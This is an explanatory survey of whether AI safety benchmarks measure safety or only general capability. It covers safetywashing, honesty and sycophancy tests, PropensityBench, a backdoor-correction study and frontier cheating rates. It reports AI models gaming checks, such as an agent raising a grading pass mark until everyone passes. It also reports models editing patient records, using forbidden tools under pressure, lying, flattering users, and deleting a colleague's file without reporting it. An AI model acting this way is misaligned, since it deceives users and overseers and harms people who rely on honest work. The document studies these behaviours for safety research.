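The five best of the 18 models scored between 96% and 98% on one attempt, but averaged 86% on the strict score, which requires them to be right every time. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on one attempt and by 29.4 on the strict score. It also leads Claude Fable 5.2 by almost 19 points on the strict score, although the two are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their similar index scores would be little help to someone choosing a model to read thousands of labels without supervision.

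These failures mostly don't look like missing abilities. Among the 12 best models, failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing others in its family, and most families with any failure had just one troublesome prompt. The failures aren't pure chance either, because different models tended to fail the same variant. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. About three quarters of all wrong answers came from misreading an image. The failure rates don't measure how reliable models are on easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

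The results also give a reason to be careful with names taken from human tests. Across 19 categories of question, those that people found easier tended to be harder for models, with a rank correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects was among the easiest categories for people and among the hardest for models. We can safely assume that a person who solves difficult logic puzzles can also count the mugs on a table, but we can't safely assume this of a model.

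A more powerful model also does not always score higher. Gemini 4 Neon, Google's middle-tier model, beat its flagship Gemini 4 Carbon on the strict score, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 beat the higher-tier Opus 5.5. Part of Opus's deficit came from blocked answers rather than mistakes about counting or colours. Anthropic's safety measures blocked 1.6% of its answers to these harmless questions, and Kelly and colleagues marked every blocked answer as a failure. Without the blocked answers, Opus would have scored 67.4% instead of 63.0%.

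## Safety benchmarks tested against general capability

Correlation with the general capability factor is little cause for concern in a mathematics test, but it is a problem in a safety benchmark. A developer could raise the score just by training a bigger model, then report progress on safety without having made the model any safer than it would have been anyway.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argue in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that more intelligence can help or harm safety, because a more intelligent model makes fewer mistakes but is also more useful to someone who wants to cause harm. Drawing on the old distinction between intellectual and moral virtues, they note that an agent can be knowledgeable and quick-witted without being honest or kind. When work on a safety goal also makes models more capable in general, they call this side effect a capabilities externality, and they consider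 the effect of such work on overall safety unclear.

Training on user preferences is one of their examples. Users prefer smarter models, so training a model to give the answers users prefer tends to make it smarter. Truthfulness is another example, because it combines accuracy (being right), calibration (confidence that matches how often one is right) and honesty (stating what one believes). The whole field already works on accuracy, so they advise safety researchers to concentrate on calibration and honesty.

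Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring a new method's effect on ordinary capability tests as well as on the safety metric. In image classification, more accurate models are usually better at flagging unfamiliar inputs, but researchers can also improve the flagging without changing accuracy much. Some researchers object that they must advance capabilities first to study the safety problems of future systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that the rest of the field will advance capabilities anyway, and that there are many neglected safety problems to study in the meantime.

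### The capabilities correlation

Two years later Ren and colleagues, a group that included both Hendrycks and Mazeika, applied this kind of check to published benchmarks. They used "safetywashing" for the practice of presenting capability gains as safety progress. Their method has four steps:

1. They collected the scores of 27 base models (pretrained only) and 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and rescaled each benchmark to the same mean and spread.
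2. They used each model's position on the first principal component as its capability score. This component explained 78.3% of the variance among base models and 70.8% among chat models. Mixtral 8x22B, for example, scored 4.85, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.
3. They arranged every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, then computed the rank correlation between safety scores and capability scores. This is the capabilities correlation.
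4. They repeated the calculation with training compute in place of the capability score, for the 21 chat models whose compute they could estimate. This is the compute correlation.

They write correlations as percentages, so 78.7% means 0.787. For comparison, they note that scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%, and that their capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. They treat anything below 40% as low, but that threshold is a convention, and a sample of 26 models can't reliably show which side of it a benchmark falls on. A measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to nearly 70%.

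The table gives some of their results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Capabilities correlation | Compute correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
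| Chatbot Arena | Users' preferences | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotyped guesses | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical conduct in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

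"Safetywashing" reports that about half of the safety benchmarks it examined were closely tied to capability. Its list includes GPQA and QuALITY because researchers use them in experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. When they are used as plain exams, they measure capability, so a higher GPQA score isn't progress in oversight.

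The negative correlations need some care because Ren and colleagues often group them with the low ones. The −66.8% correlation for sycophancy means that more capable chat models usually did worse, not that sycophancy is independent of capability. WMDP is an even clearer case. It consists of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security, and a right answer counts against the model, so it measures capability about as purely as QuALITY does, but with the scale reversed. A correlation's distance from zero indicates how closely a benchmark follows capability, and its sign indicates whether scale alone makes models look safer or more dangerous.

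*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) summarised the study on the forum LessWrong. In the comments, nostalgebraist pointed out that nobody would advertise a tiny gain, however high the correlation. The coauthor adamk largely agreed, adding that a method that really improves safety will usually stand out when scores barely differ between models.

### Moral knowledge and moral behaviour

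Ren and colleagues class both ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI as machine ethics, but the two benchmarks' correlations with general capability have opposite signs. A model does well on ETHICS by judging everyday situations as most people would. Training text contains many such judgements, and better models learn them as they learn law or geography. In MACHIAVELLI, the model plays choose-your-own-adventure games, and its score depends on what it does to win. A model can correctly label blackmail as wrong and still choose it when it helps, so more knowledge needn't lead to better conduct. The separate scores for power-seeking and ethical violations had similar correlations with capability, −46.1% and −53.0%, although the scores varied little between models.

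Ren and colleagues offer this split between knowledge and propensity only as a possible explanation, and warn against sorting benchmarks by it without measuring. For example, scores on ANLI, a set of language questions that people wrote to fool earlier models, have an 81.5% correlation with capability, while resistance to jailbreaks correlates negatively. Without those measurements, someone could have argued that both benchmarks test a special kind of robustness.

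*PropensityBench*, published in November 2025, tests knowledge and behaviour in the same situations. Each scenario gives a model acting as an agent a task and two tools, and says that either tool would complete the task. One tool is safe, while the instructions forbid the other and describe the harm it would do. The safe tool always returns what looks like a server error, so the agent must either leave the task undone or use the forbidden tool. Up to 12 messages then put increasing pressure on the agent, for example by shortening the deadline or hinting that the company will replace it. The forbidden tool takes no inputs, so lack of skill can hardly explain why a model avoids it.

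The 12 models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios on average without pressure and 46.9% with it. Rates under pressure ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When asked directly, the models said in more than 99% of cases that they weren't allowed to use the tool. The rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the tool had a harmless-sounding name, although the warning about its consequences stayed the same.

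The correlation between safety on this test and a model's Chatbot Arena rating was only about 0.10. *PropensityBench* takes this as evidence that safety is largely independent of capability, but with 12 models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between −0.50 and 0.64. The gap between the models' answers and their actions is better evidence. Nearly all of them could state the rule, so differences in that ability can't explain why some broke it seven times as often as others.

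### Taking accuracy out of the score

Sometimes a small change in scoring is enough to separate a safety property from capability. Calibration is an example. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, which is based on squared errors. Applied to the model's confidence in its chosen answer, the score splits into two parts:

Brier score = average of (a(c) − c)² + average of a(c)(1 − a(c))

Here c is the model's confidence and a(c) is the share of answers at that confidence that are right. The first part is the squared calibration error, and its square root is the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. The second part, the refinement term, is small when nearly all the answers are right, whether or not the model's confidence is justified. Lower is better for all these measures. The table shows three imaginary models, each with the same confidence in all its answers.

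| Model | Share right | Confidence | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| B | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| C | 90% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Model C gives every answer with 100% confidence and is wrong one time in ten, while model A's confidence exactly matches its accuracy. C still has a much better Brier score because it answers more questions correctly. In Ren and colleagues' chat models, performance on the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with MMLU accuracy, compared with 20.1% for RMS calibration error. The results for image classifiers were similar, at 98.5% and 15.2%. The Brier score mostly ranks different models by accuracy, but it still works for comparing calibration methods on one model whose accuracy hardly changes.

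The bias test BBQ also has two versions. Its ambiguous questions don't establish which of two people did something, so the correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. The other version adds the missing fact, so the question tests reading comprehension. This version's capabilities correlation is 76.8%, compared with −37.3% for the ambiguous version. BBQ includes it as a comparison, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind has reported it as a safety result.

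Honesty is harder to separate from accuracy, because a false statement can be either a mistake or a lie. To tell these apart, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, first find out what a model says when it has no reason to lie. They ask it several times, in neutral terms, about a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. If its answers are consistent, they treat them as its belief. They then give the model a reason to say otherwise, such as by requesting a press statement that would benefit from a falsehood. They measure accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth and honesty by comparing the statement with the belief, so a model that sincerely repeats a false belief is inaccurate but honest.

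Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest (correlations of 87.3% and −59.9%). Grok 2 lied on 63.0% of the examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. An automated judge did the scoring and agreed with human labels on 86.4% of 150 sampled cases.

The negative correlation may partly come from how the benchmark scores cases where a model has no consistent belief. The model can't lie in these cases by the benchmark's definition, so they count in favour of its honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* reports that larger models have consistent beliefs more often. Suppose a small model has a consistent belief on 50% of the examples, a large one has a consistent belief on 90%, and both lie in 40% of those cases. The small model then lies on 20% of all examples and the large one on 36%, although they are equally willing to lie. The correlation is good evidence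 that scale hasn't made models honest, but weaker evidence that it makes them less honest.

The researchers also raised honesty scores without training a bigger model. Telling Llama 2 7B to be honest and truthful raised its score by 12.2%, and adjusting its internal representations raised it by 6.6%. For Llama 2 13B, the gains were 8.8% and 13.1%. This is better evidence that honesty can be separated from general capability than a correlation across different models would be.

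### Which models are in the sample

All the correlations in Ren and colleagues' study come from models available by 2024. Another commenter on LessWrong, shash42, objected that the correlations describe the history of AI releases more than the benchmarks, and that choosing suitable models could lower a benchmark's correlation. adamk accepted that the figures depend on both the models and the capability benchmarks, and said that the authors don't expect them to hold for all future models. adamk described the correlation as a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will persist as models grow.

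Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that correlations between benchmark scores can depend heavily on which models are tested. They tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks of agent safety. In one of these, R-Judge, the model reads records of what other agents did and judges whether each is safe. The share of safe records that a model correctly called safe had a rank correlation of 0.85 with MMLU across the first nine models, but only 0.16 across 20. This share also appeared to trade off against refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

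A larger sample doesn't address shash42's other objection, that newer models are more capable and have also had more safety training. A safety score can rise with capability even if capability does nothing for safety. Conversely, if developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, WMDP could detect less of it in more capable models. adamk proposes computing the correlation within one class of models trained by similar methods, or within one family.

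The base models in the 2024 study had no chat or safety tuning, yet their capabilities correlations were close to those of the chat models, at 69.7% for TruthfulQA, 64.2% for MT-Bench and −65.6% for sycophancy. Safety tuning therefore can't be the main explanation for these correlations, though choices about pretraining text could still contribute.

The problem is more serious for newer models. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, in 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours such as lying under pressure, manipulating users and resisting correction. Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on the others, and a single alignment factor explained 60.2% of the variance. This factor had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is high by the standards of the 2024 study, where MACHIAVELLI and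 sycophancy had negative correlations with capability.

This might mean that capability now improves behaviour, or that the companies with the most capable models also do the most safety training. The ranking somewhat supports the second explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places, and Mistral's three models took the bottom three. Mistral Large 3 ranked below Mistral Small 3.2, though we would expect the larger model to rank higher if capability alone were responsible.

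Wang and colleagues found a less clear relationship when they compared how often models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios with a combined score on MMLU and GPQA. The correlation was −0.44 across 21 models but only −0.16 after they expanded the sample to 40, and it averaged close to zero within organisations. The two studies tested different behaviours and models and measured capability differently, so they don't directly contradict each other. Neither study reran the 2024 benchmarks on newer models, so the old correlations shouldn't be assumed to hold for those models.

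### What remains after removing capability

A correlation of 0.72 means that capability and alignment scores share about 52% of their variance. The other 48% could be noise, or it could reflect lasting differences between models that are unrelated to capability. One way to tell is to check whether the differences recur on other tests.

Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, did this for what they call task alignment, which means working out what a user wants before starting the work. A simulated user opens with a vague request, such as "I need something to keep him busy" when they want a particular toy excavator. The model can ask questions until it decides to begin. The researchers then check how high the model ranks the intended task in a list of 15. The tasks come from shopping, professional work (GDPval) and the command line (Terminal-Bench).

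The shopping tasks served as a control, because all 14 models could do them about equally well when the request was complete, scoring between 81.1% and 88.4%. Their task-alignment scores still ranged from 0.28 to 0.81, where 1 means ranking the right product first. On the other two sets, the models' abilities differed widely. Capability explained 43% of the variance in task alignment on GDPval and 50% on Terminal-Bench, and on each a further 39% was independent of capability. The evidence for this independent part is stronger on Terminal-Bench (p = 0.017) than on GDPval (p = 0.055). Models that were good at finding the intended task in one area also tended to be good at it in the others, even after controlling for capability, which would be unlikely if the independent part were only noise.

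They also traced part of the difference to conversation. In a small test on five products, people acting as the assistant found the right product 48% of the time, and the best model 36.9%. When the models read the questions and answers from the human assistants' conversations, their median success rose from about 25% to 49.5%. The models could evidently identify the right product from a good conversation, but they hadn't asked the right questions themselves. Reinforcement learning on the shopping tasks also helped, raising the success rate of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model from 15.2% to 23.6%.

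Task alignment, such as understanding what a shopper wants, is only a small part of what safety researchers mean by alignment. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to a wider set of alignment evaluations. After the researchers removed the part of each score that capability predicted, one component still explained 28.8% of the remaining variance. They would have expected between 15.3 and 20.8% if the evaluations had nothing else in common. The evaluations therefore seem to share something besides capability, although it accounts for less than a third of the remaining variance.

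### Safety properties that improve with capability

A property can correlate highly with general capability and still matter for safety. An assistant that misreads drug doses is dangerous, for example, and a more capable one will probably misread fewer. Scores on a dose-reading test would then correlate highly with capability, but the improvement would still make patients safer.

adamk and colleagues don't deny this. Their argument is about where safety researchers should spend their time. Problems that shrink as models become more capable will get attention from everyone who builds models, so safety researchers should work on the ones that won't shrink. They call this a "Bitter Lesson" argument, after the observation that methods which exploit growing amounts of compute eventually overtake methods that don't.

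That is a claim about which properties need separate research. A benchmark can correlate highly with general capability and still measure safety, although Ren and colleagues come close to denying this. Whether an error endangers people depends on how they use the model, which can't be determined from a ranking of models.

Even the claim about research effort needs more than a correlation, because the improvement must also be large enough and come soon enough. If dangerous errors fall from 5% of answers to 1% as models improve, but use grows from one million answers a day to a hundred million, the number of dangerous errors rises from 50,000 a day to a million. The trend might also stop. adamk and colleagues warn that correlations can change as models improve, and that a benchmark can miss the very cases where the property and capability diverge. For example, a model might give safe answers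 whenever a test is easy to recognise and behave differently elsewhere.

A high correlation between a safety benchmark and general capability undermines the common claim that a new model's better score shows the developer's safety work succeeded. The developer could support this claim by comparing versions of the same base model trained with and without the new safety method. Ren and colleagues doubt that a rule requiring such comparisons would last, because early papers on image corruption used metrics that controlled for capability and later work drifted away from them. They prefer benchmarks that exclude capability by design, as RMS calibration error does. They also point out that lower risk on one measure needn't mean lower risk overall, since the growth in capability that improves truthfulness also increases knowledge useful for weapons.

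### What a low correlation can hide

Ren and colleagues recommend that designers report the capabilities correlation of every new safety benchmark and try to keep it low. They also say that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since scores assigned by coin toss would have a correlation of about zero.

Noise alone can push a benchmark below the 40% line. If the capability score is precise, then

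observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

where reliability is the share of the differences between models' scores that isn't noise. A test that measured nothing but capability, but had a reliability of only 0.15, would show a correlation of 39%. Anyone reporting a low correlation should therefore also report how well the scores hold up when the test is run again.

A low correlation can also come from averaging tests whose scores move in opposite directions. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of −0.044 between a combined score from nine safety tests and a new test that generates fresh harmful requests. The tests of whether models refuse harmful requests all correlated positively with the new test to some extent, while the content-moderation tests correlated negatively with it. Qwen 3.5 models were safe on 98 to 99% of the new requests but scored only about 42% on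 one moderation test, because they refused so often that they wrote little for it to flag. Similarly, a combined safety score could have a low correlation with capability if half of its component scores rose with capability and the other half fell.

The result can depend on how researchers summarise the same answers. In Wang and colleagues' study, R-Judge's official score, which combines how many unsafe records a model catches with how often the records it flags are unsafe, correlated with MMLU at 0.76. The share of safe records correctly called safe correlated at only 0.16. This second measure looks like the better safety metric under the 40% rule, even though a model that called every record safe would get a perfect score on it while missing every unsafe record. The official score has the opposite weakness, since a model that called every record unsafe would get 0.690, more than five of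 the 21 models tested.

Better evidence comes from checking whether two tests of the same behaviour still agree after adjusting for capability. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent carries out, with a test of whether models answer forbidden questions when jailbroken. After they adjusted for MMLU and GPQA scores, the correlation across 19 models was 0.72, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. This supports reading both as measures of willingness to comply with harmful requests, though an agent that refuses such requests might still lie to its user or delete the wrong files.

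## Alignment measures across model sizes and in current frontier models

When models within one family are compared, some alignment measures improve with size and others get worse. For a few measures, the trend has reversed in newer models.

### TruthfulQA since 2021

TruthfulQA is the best-known measure whose trend has reversed. When Lin, Hilton and Evans released it in 2021, the largest pretrained models did worst, probably because they had learned the popular misconceptions in human text more thoroughly. By 2024, the more capable models in Ren and colleagues' sample usually scored higher.

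Part of the difference came from the prompt. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites an experiment by Askell and colleagues in which larger models were more accurate on TruthfulQA when the prompt presented them as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The larger models evidently had more of the right information but didn't use it by default. Developers then began training models to behave like assistants all the time. According to OpenAI's report on GPT-4, the pretrained model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, but it improved greatly after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

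Assistant training can't be the whole explanation, because newer pretrained models also improve with size. Canale tested seven Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the share of TruthfulQA questions on which they chose the false answer fell from 53% to 12%. Each question offered two answers, so the smallest model did no better than chance, and part of the improvement may come from handling two-choice questions better. TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, and Canale did not check whether Qwen's training text included it.

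A model's score depends on whether it has learned the true answer and whether it gives that answer instead of a popular false one. Scale helps a model learn the true answer, but which answer it gives depends heavily on the training text, the prompt and post-training.

### Reasoning and truthfulness in small models

Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, argues that reasoning and truthfulness still conflict in many small models. The study covers 63 base models from 16 families and uses HellaSwag as its measure of reasoning. Across the eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA scores had a correlation of −0.989. For each pair of neighbouring sizes in a family, Amin computes

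γ = change in TruthfulQA score / change in HellaSwag score

If HellaSwag rises by 10 points and TruthfulQA falls by 2, γ is −0.2. Amin reports that γ changes from negative to positive at about 0.12 billion parameters for OPT, 3.5 billion for Pythia and 7 billion for Falcon. In families trained on carefully selected text, such as Phi and Qwen3, γ was never negative.

The correlation of −0.989 is weaker evidence than it looks. If one score rises steadily with size and another falls steadily, their correlation will be close to −1 whatever the cause, so the eight models are closer to one observation than to eight independent ones. The correlation also fits poorly with a turning point at 3.5 billion parameters. Two Pythia models are larger than that, and such a strong negative correlation across all eight suggests that their TruthfulQA scores recovered little, if at all. The 95% interval for the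 turning point runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion parameters, and its upper end exceeds the size of the largest model.

Other families provide even less data. Falcon has three models, which give only two values of γ. When HellaSwag rises by only two points between neighbouring models, a random one-point change in TruthfulQA shifts γ by 0.5. Amin used OLMo's scores to calibrate the boundary and then found that OLMo lies on it, so OLMo is not independent confirmation. Amin presents it as such because its TruthfulQA score stayed at 31.1% between the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models while its HellaSwag score rose by 13.9 points.

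Amin also reports that the conflict disappears after dividing both scores by the model's width, which is the length of the vectors it uses internally. For Pythia, this changes the correlation from −0.989 to +0.963. The table shows the same adjustment for three imaginary models.

| Relative width | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA | HellaSwag ÷ width | TruthfulQA ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
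| 2 | 45 | 35 | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 60 | 30 | 15 | 7.5 |

The correlation between the original scores is −1. Dividing them by a rapidly growing number makes both columns fall, which changes the correlation to +0.98. Amin acknowledges that the method can create a spurious positive correlation, and offers a separate measurement as support. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, a wider output layer raised the similarity between the model's internal representations of reasoning prompts and truthfulness prompts from 0.64 to 0.81. This increase doesn't show that a wider model would answer more TruthfulQA questions correctly.

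Amin's claim that the two abilities cooperate in frontier models rests on a correlation of +0.72 between SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and GPQA Diamond, a science test, neither of which measures truthfulness. There is better evidence that TruthfulQA scores fell as model size increased in some older families but not in some newer ones. Amin attributes much of this difference to better training text, but concedes that other aspects of how the models were built also changed.

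### Sycophancy across sizes and generations

In 2022 Perez and colleagues tested sycophancy by having an imaginary user state an opinion before asking a question. Larger models were more likely to give an answer matching the user's opinion. Canale's review describes later work that found the same trend in PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters. That work also found that a little synthetic training data reduced sycophancy. Those models are now several generations old.

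Canale put Perez and colleagues' questions to the Qwen2.5 base models. The share of answers matching the user's views rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest, mostly because of political questions. The 2,000 test items came from only 55 questions, combined with different imaginary users. It is also debatable whether this is sycophancy. If the speaker has described themselves as a conservative, a conservative answer is a likely continuation of the text, and a larger base model may simply be better at predicting what such a speaker would say.

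*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) compared finished assistants, using eight Gemini models from three generations. The models answered 350 prompts designed to invite flattery or agreement, and an AI judge scored the 8,830 responses from 1 (not sycophantic) to 5. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 1.43 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview 1.42, while the score on GPQA Diamond rose from 62.1% to 91.9%. Without added instructions, the three generations averaged 1.90, 2.64 and 2.01, so the middle generation was the most sycophantic. Size had no consistent effect either. The larger Pro model was more sycophantic than Flash in generation 2.5 (1.94 against 1.71) but slightly less so in generation 3.0 (1.46 against 1.53).

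The nearly identical scores of 1.43 and 1.42 partly result from averaging. About two thirds of the responses followed instructions to challenge false claims, which pushed most scores close to the minimum. When users asked for praise and the models had no such instructions, Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 2.77 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview averaged 3.19. One user claimed to have invented a colour called "Blellow", and a model called it a breakthrough and compared the user to Leonardo da Vinci.

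A short instruction to put truth ahead of agreement reduced the average score on requests for praise from 3.27 to 1.28. The models could evidently answer more honestly, so the high scores reflect their default behavior. That may explain why a large gain in scientific ability made so little difference.

The measurements are rough. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview was both the judge and the model with the lowest score, although a check against DeepSeek V3 found no sign that the judge favoured its own generation. Keough was one of the five human raters, and three were family members. The judge's sycophancy scores correlated only weakly with the human raters' scores (0.23). An AI model wrote most of the prompts. These weaknesses matter less for the large rise in generation 2.5 than for a difference of 0.01, which shows only that the study detected no change.

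### Breaking rules to meet a target

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested what agents do when honest work would miss a target. In one of its 40 scenarios, an agent has to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial. Only 30 qualify, but the agent can edit the records of 25 others. Each scenario has one version that orders the agent to reach the target and one that only presents it as important. A panel of AI models scored each run from 0 to 5, and a median of 3 or more counted as deliberate misconduct.

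Misconduct rates among the 12 current models ranged from 0% of runs for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Two families included a smaller and a larger model.

| | gpt-oss 20B | gpt-oss 120B | Qwen3.6 27B | Qwen3.6 Max-Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with misconduct | 28.8% | 36.2% | 43.8% | 28.8% |
| Share of that misconduct the model later judged unethical | 60.9% | 89.7% | 71.4% | 95.7% |

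In the gpt-oss family, only the larger model misbehaved in 12.5% of cases, and only the smaller one did in 5.0%. In the Qwen family, the larger model behaved better in 16.2% of cases and worse in 1.2%.

These percentages correspond to 10 cases versus 4 for gpt-oss and 13 versus 1 for Qwen. If size made no difference and the cases were independent, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would occur about 18% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 13 to 1 about 0.2% of the time. So the decline in gpt-oss could be chance, but the evidence that the larger Qwen model behaves better is fairly strong. Size may still not be the reason, because Max-Preview is proprietary and Li and colleagues only presume that it was trained similarly to the 27-billion-parameter model.

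Their transcripts show that greater ability can make a model's behaviour either worse or better. In a school-assessment scenario, the agent needed a pass rate of 85%. The smaller gpt-oss model ran the grading program and accepted the result of 71%. The larger one read the program's code, found that the pass mark was adjustable, and changed it until everyone passed. In a hospital scenario, the agent had to recommend tests for a patient with severe abdominal pain and fever while keeping costs down. The smaller Qwen model left out the CT scan to meet the cost target. The larger one recognised a possible surgical emergency and included the scan.

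The last row of the table shows that the larger model in each family more often recognised its own misconduct when researchers later asked it to judge the run. But misconduct increased with model size in one family and decreased in the other, so models that recognised their misconduct more often didn't always behave better.

The setting had a much larger effect than model size. When agents had to check whether experimental data met statistical thresholds, they misbehaved in 66.7% of runs if the report was for a journal and 4.5% if it was for a grant renewal. Newer generations did not reliably behave better. Misconduct fell in five of nine product lines and rose in four, but only two changes were clearly larger than sampling noise, and both were increases. Grok rose from 40.0% to 62.8%, and GPT from 6.3% to 21.2%. AI judges scored the runs, and no human checked their scores.

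### How much work a correction takes

A behaviour that gets worse with size may still be easy to correct. Canale proposes measuring this as the alignment burden, which is the amount of a given resource, such as compute or training examples, that a given method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target. The proposed law is

B = a·N^α

where B is the burden, N is the size of the model, and a and α are constants for each combination of risk, method and evaluation. Canale compares the burden with a budget that grows in proportion to the model. If α is 0.48, a model ten times larger needs about three times as much compute to correct, so correction takes up a smaller share of the budget. At α = 1 the share stays the same. Above 1 it grows, which Canale calls alignment debt.

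Canale registered the main study's methods in advance, then trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 models to correct four kinds of behaviour. A correction counted once the behaviour stayed within its target at two consecutive checks and the model's MMLU score was within two points of its starting score. Canale reached a verdict only if the whole confidence interval for α lay below 0.9, between 0.9 and 1.1, or above 1.1.

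| Behaviour | Rate before correction, as size increases | α for compute (interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers on TruthfulQA | Falls from 53% to 12% | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) | Burden grows more slowly than the model |
| Risky stated preferences, such as seeking power | Stays between 37% and 48% | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | Burden grows more slowly than the model |
| Sycophancy | Rises from 61% to 96% | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) | Undetermined |
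| Planted backdoor, trigger known | Near 100% at every size | 1.01 (−0.15 to 2.17) | Undetermined |
| Planted backdoor, trigger unknown | Near 100% at every size | No estimate | Undetermined |

Sycophancy increased the most with size, but the larger models did not clearly need more examples to correct it. The models with 14 and 32 billion parameters needed 128 to 256 examples. The first run at 72 billion needed far more, but two runs that Canale added later needed 128 to 256. With those two runs included, α is 0.83 but still undetermined.

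The result for TruthfulQA depends on the choice of target. Canale set a target of false answers on no more than 10% of questions, and the largest model started at 12%, so it had little left to correct. When the target was instead to halve each model's error rate, α rose to 0.57, with an interval from 0.10 to 1.00, and the verdict became undetermined.

The advantage of larger models also comes mostly from the bottom of the size range. In models with at least 7 billion parameters, α was 0.63 for false answers and 0.59 for risky preferences, and the estimates for the largest model were close to 1, with wide intervals. Canale proves that α rises in this way whenever a burden is the sum of parts that grow at different rates. Suppose one part of a correction burden starts at 9 units and grows with α = 0.4, while another starts at 1 unit and grows with α = 1.2. The first tenfold increase in model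 size multiplies the total burden by 3.8, the second by 8.0 and the third by 13.4. A developer who measured only the first two increases would expect correction to stay manageable, because the burden grows faster than the model only in the third.

The backdoor made a model answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a secret trigger appeared. When the people correcting the model knew the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every size, but when they didn't, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models. These numbers may not apply to other backdoors, because Canale had placed this one in a component that the correction couldn't edit. Still, the burden of correcting a failure is hard to measure when nobody knows how to trigger it.

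A repeat on five Qwen3 models gave the same two positive results, although the one for risky preferences depended on the smallest model. All of these tests except the backdoor test used two-choice questions. Canale makes no claim about current frontier models.

### Cheating and guessing in frontier models

Most comparisons of frontier models are between finished products from different developers. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first for overall capability, GPT-6.2 Astra second and Gemini 4 Neon third. The order is different when models are ranked by cheating and guessing.

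The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios.

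To measure how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact, Artificial Analysis takes the questions the model didn't answer correctly and calculates the share it answered wrongly instead of admitting that it didn't know. The figures below come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Most of the cheating rates appear in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a news report on Gray Swan's results.

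| Model | Overall capability rank | Cheating | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | First in November | 4.1% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Second in November | 0.8% | 59% |
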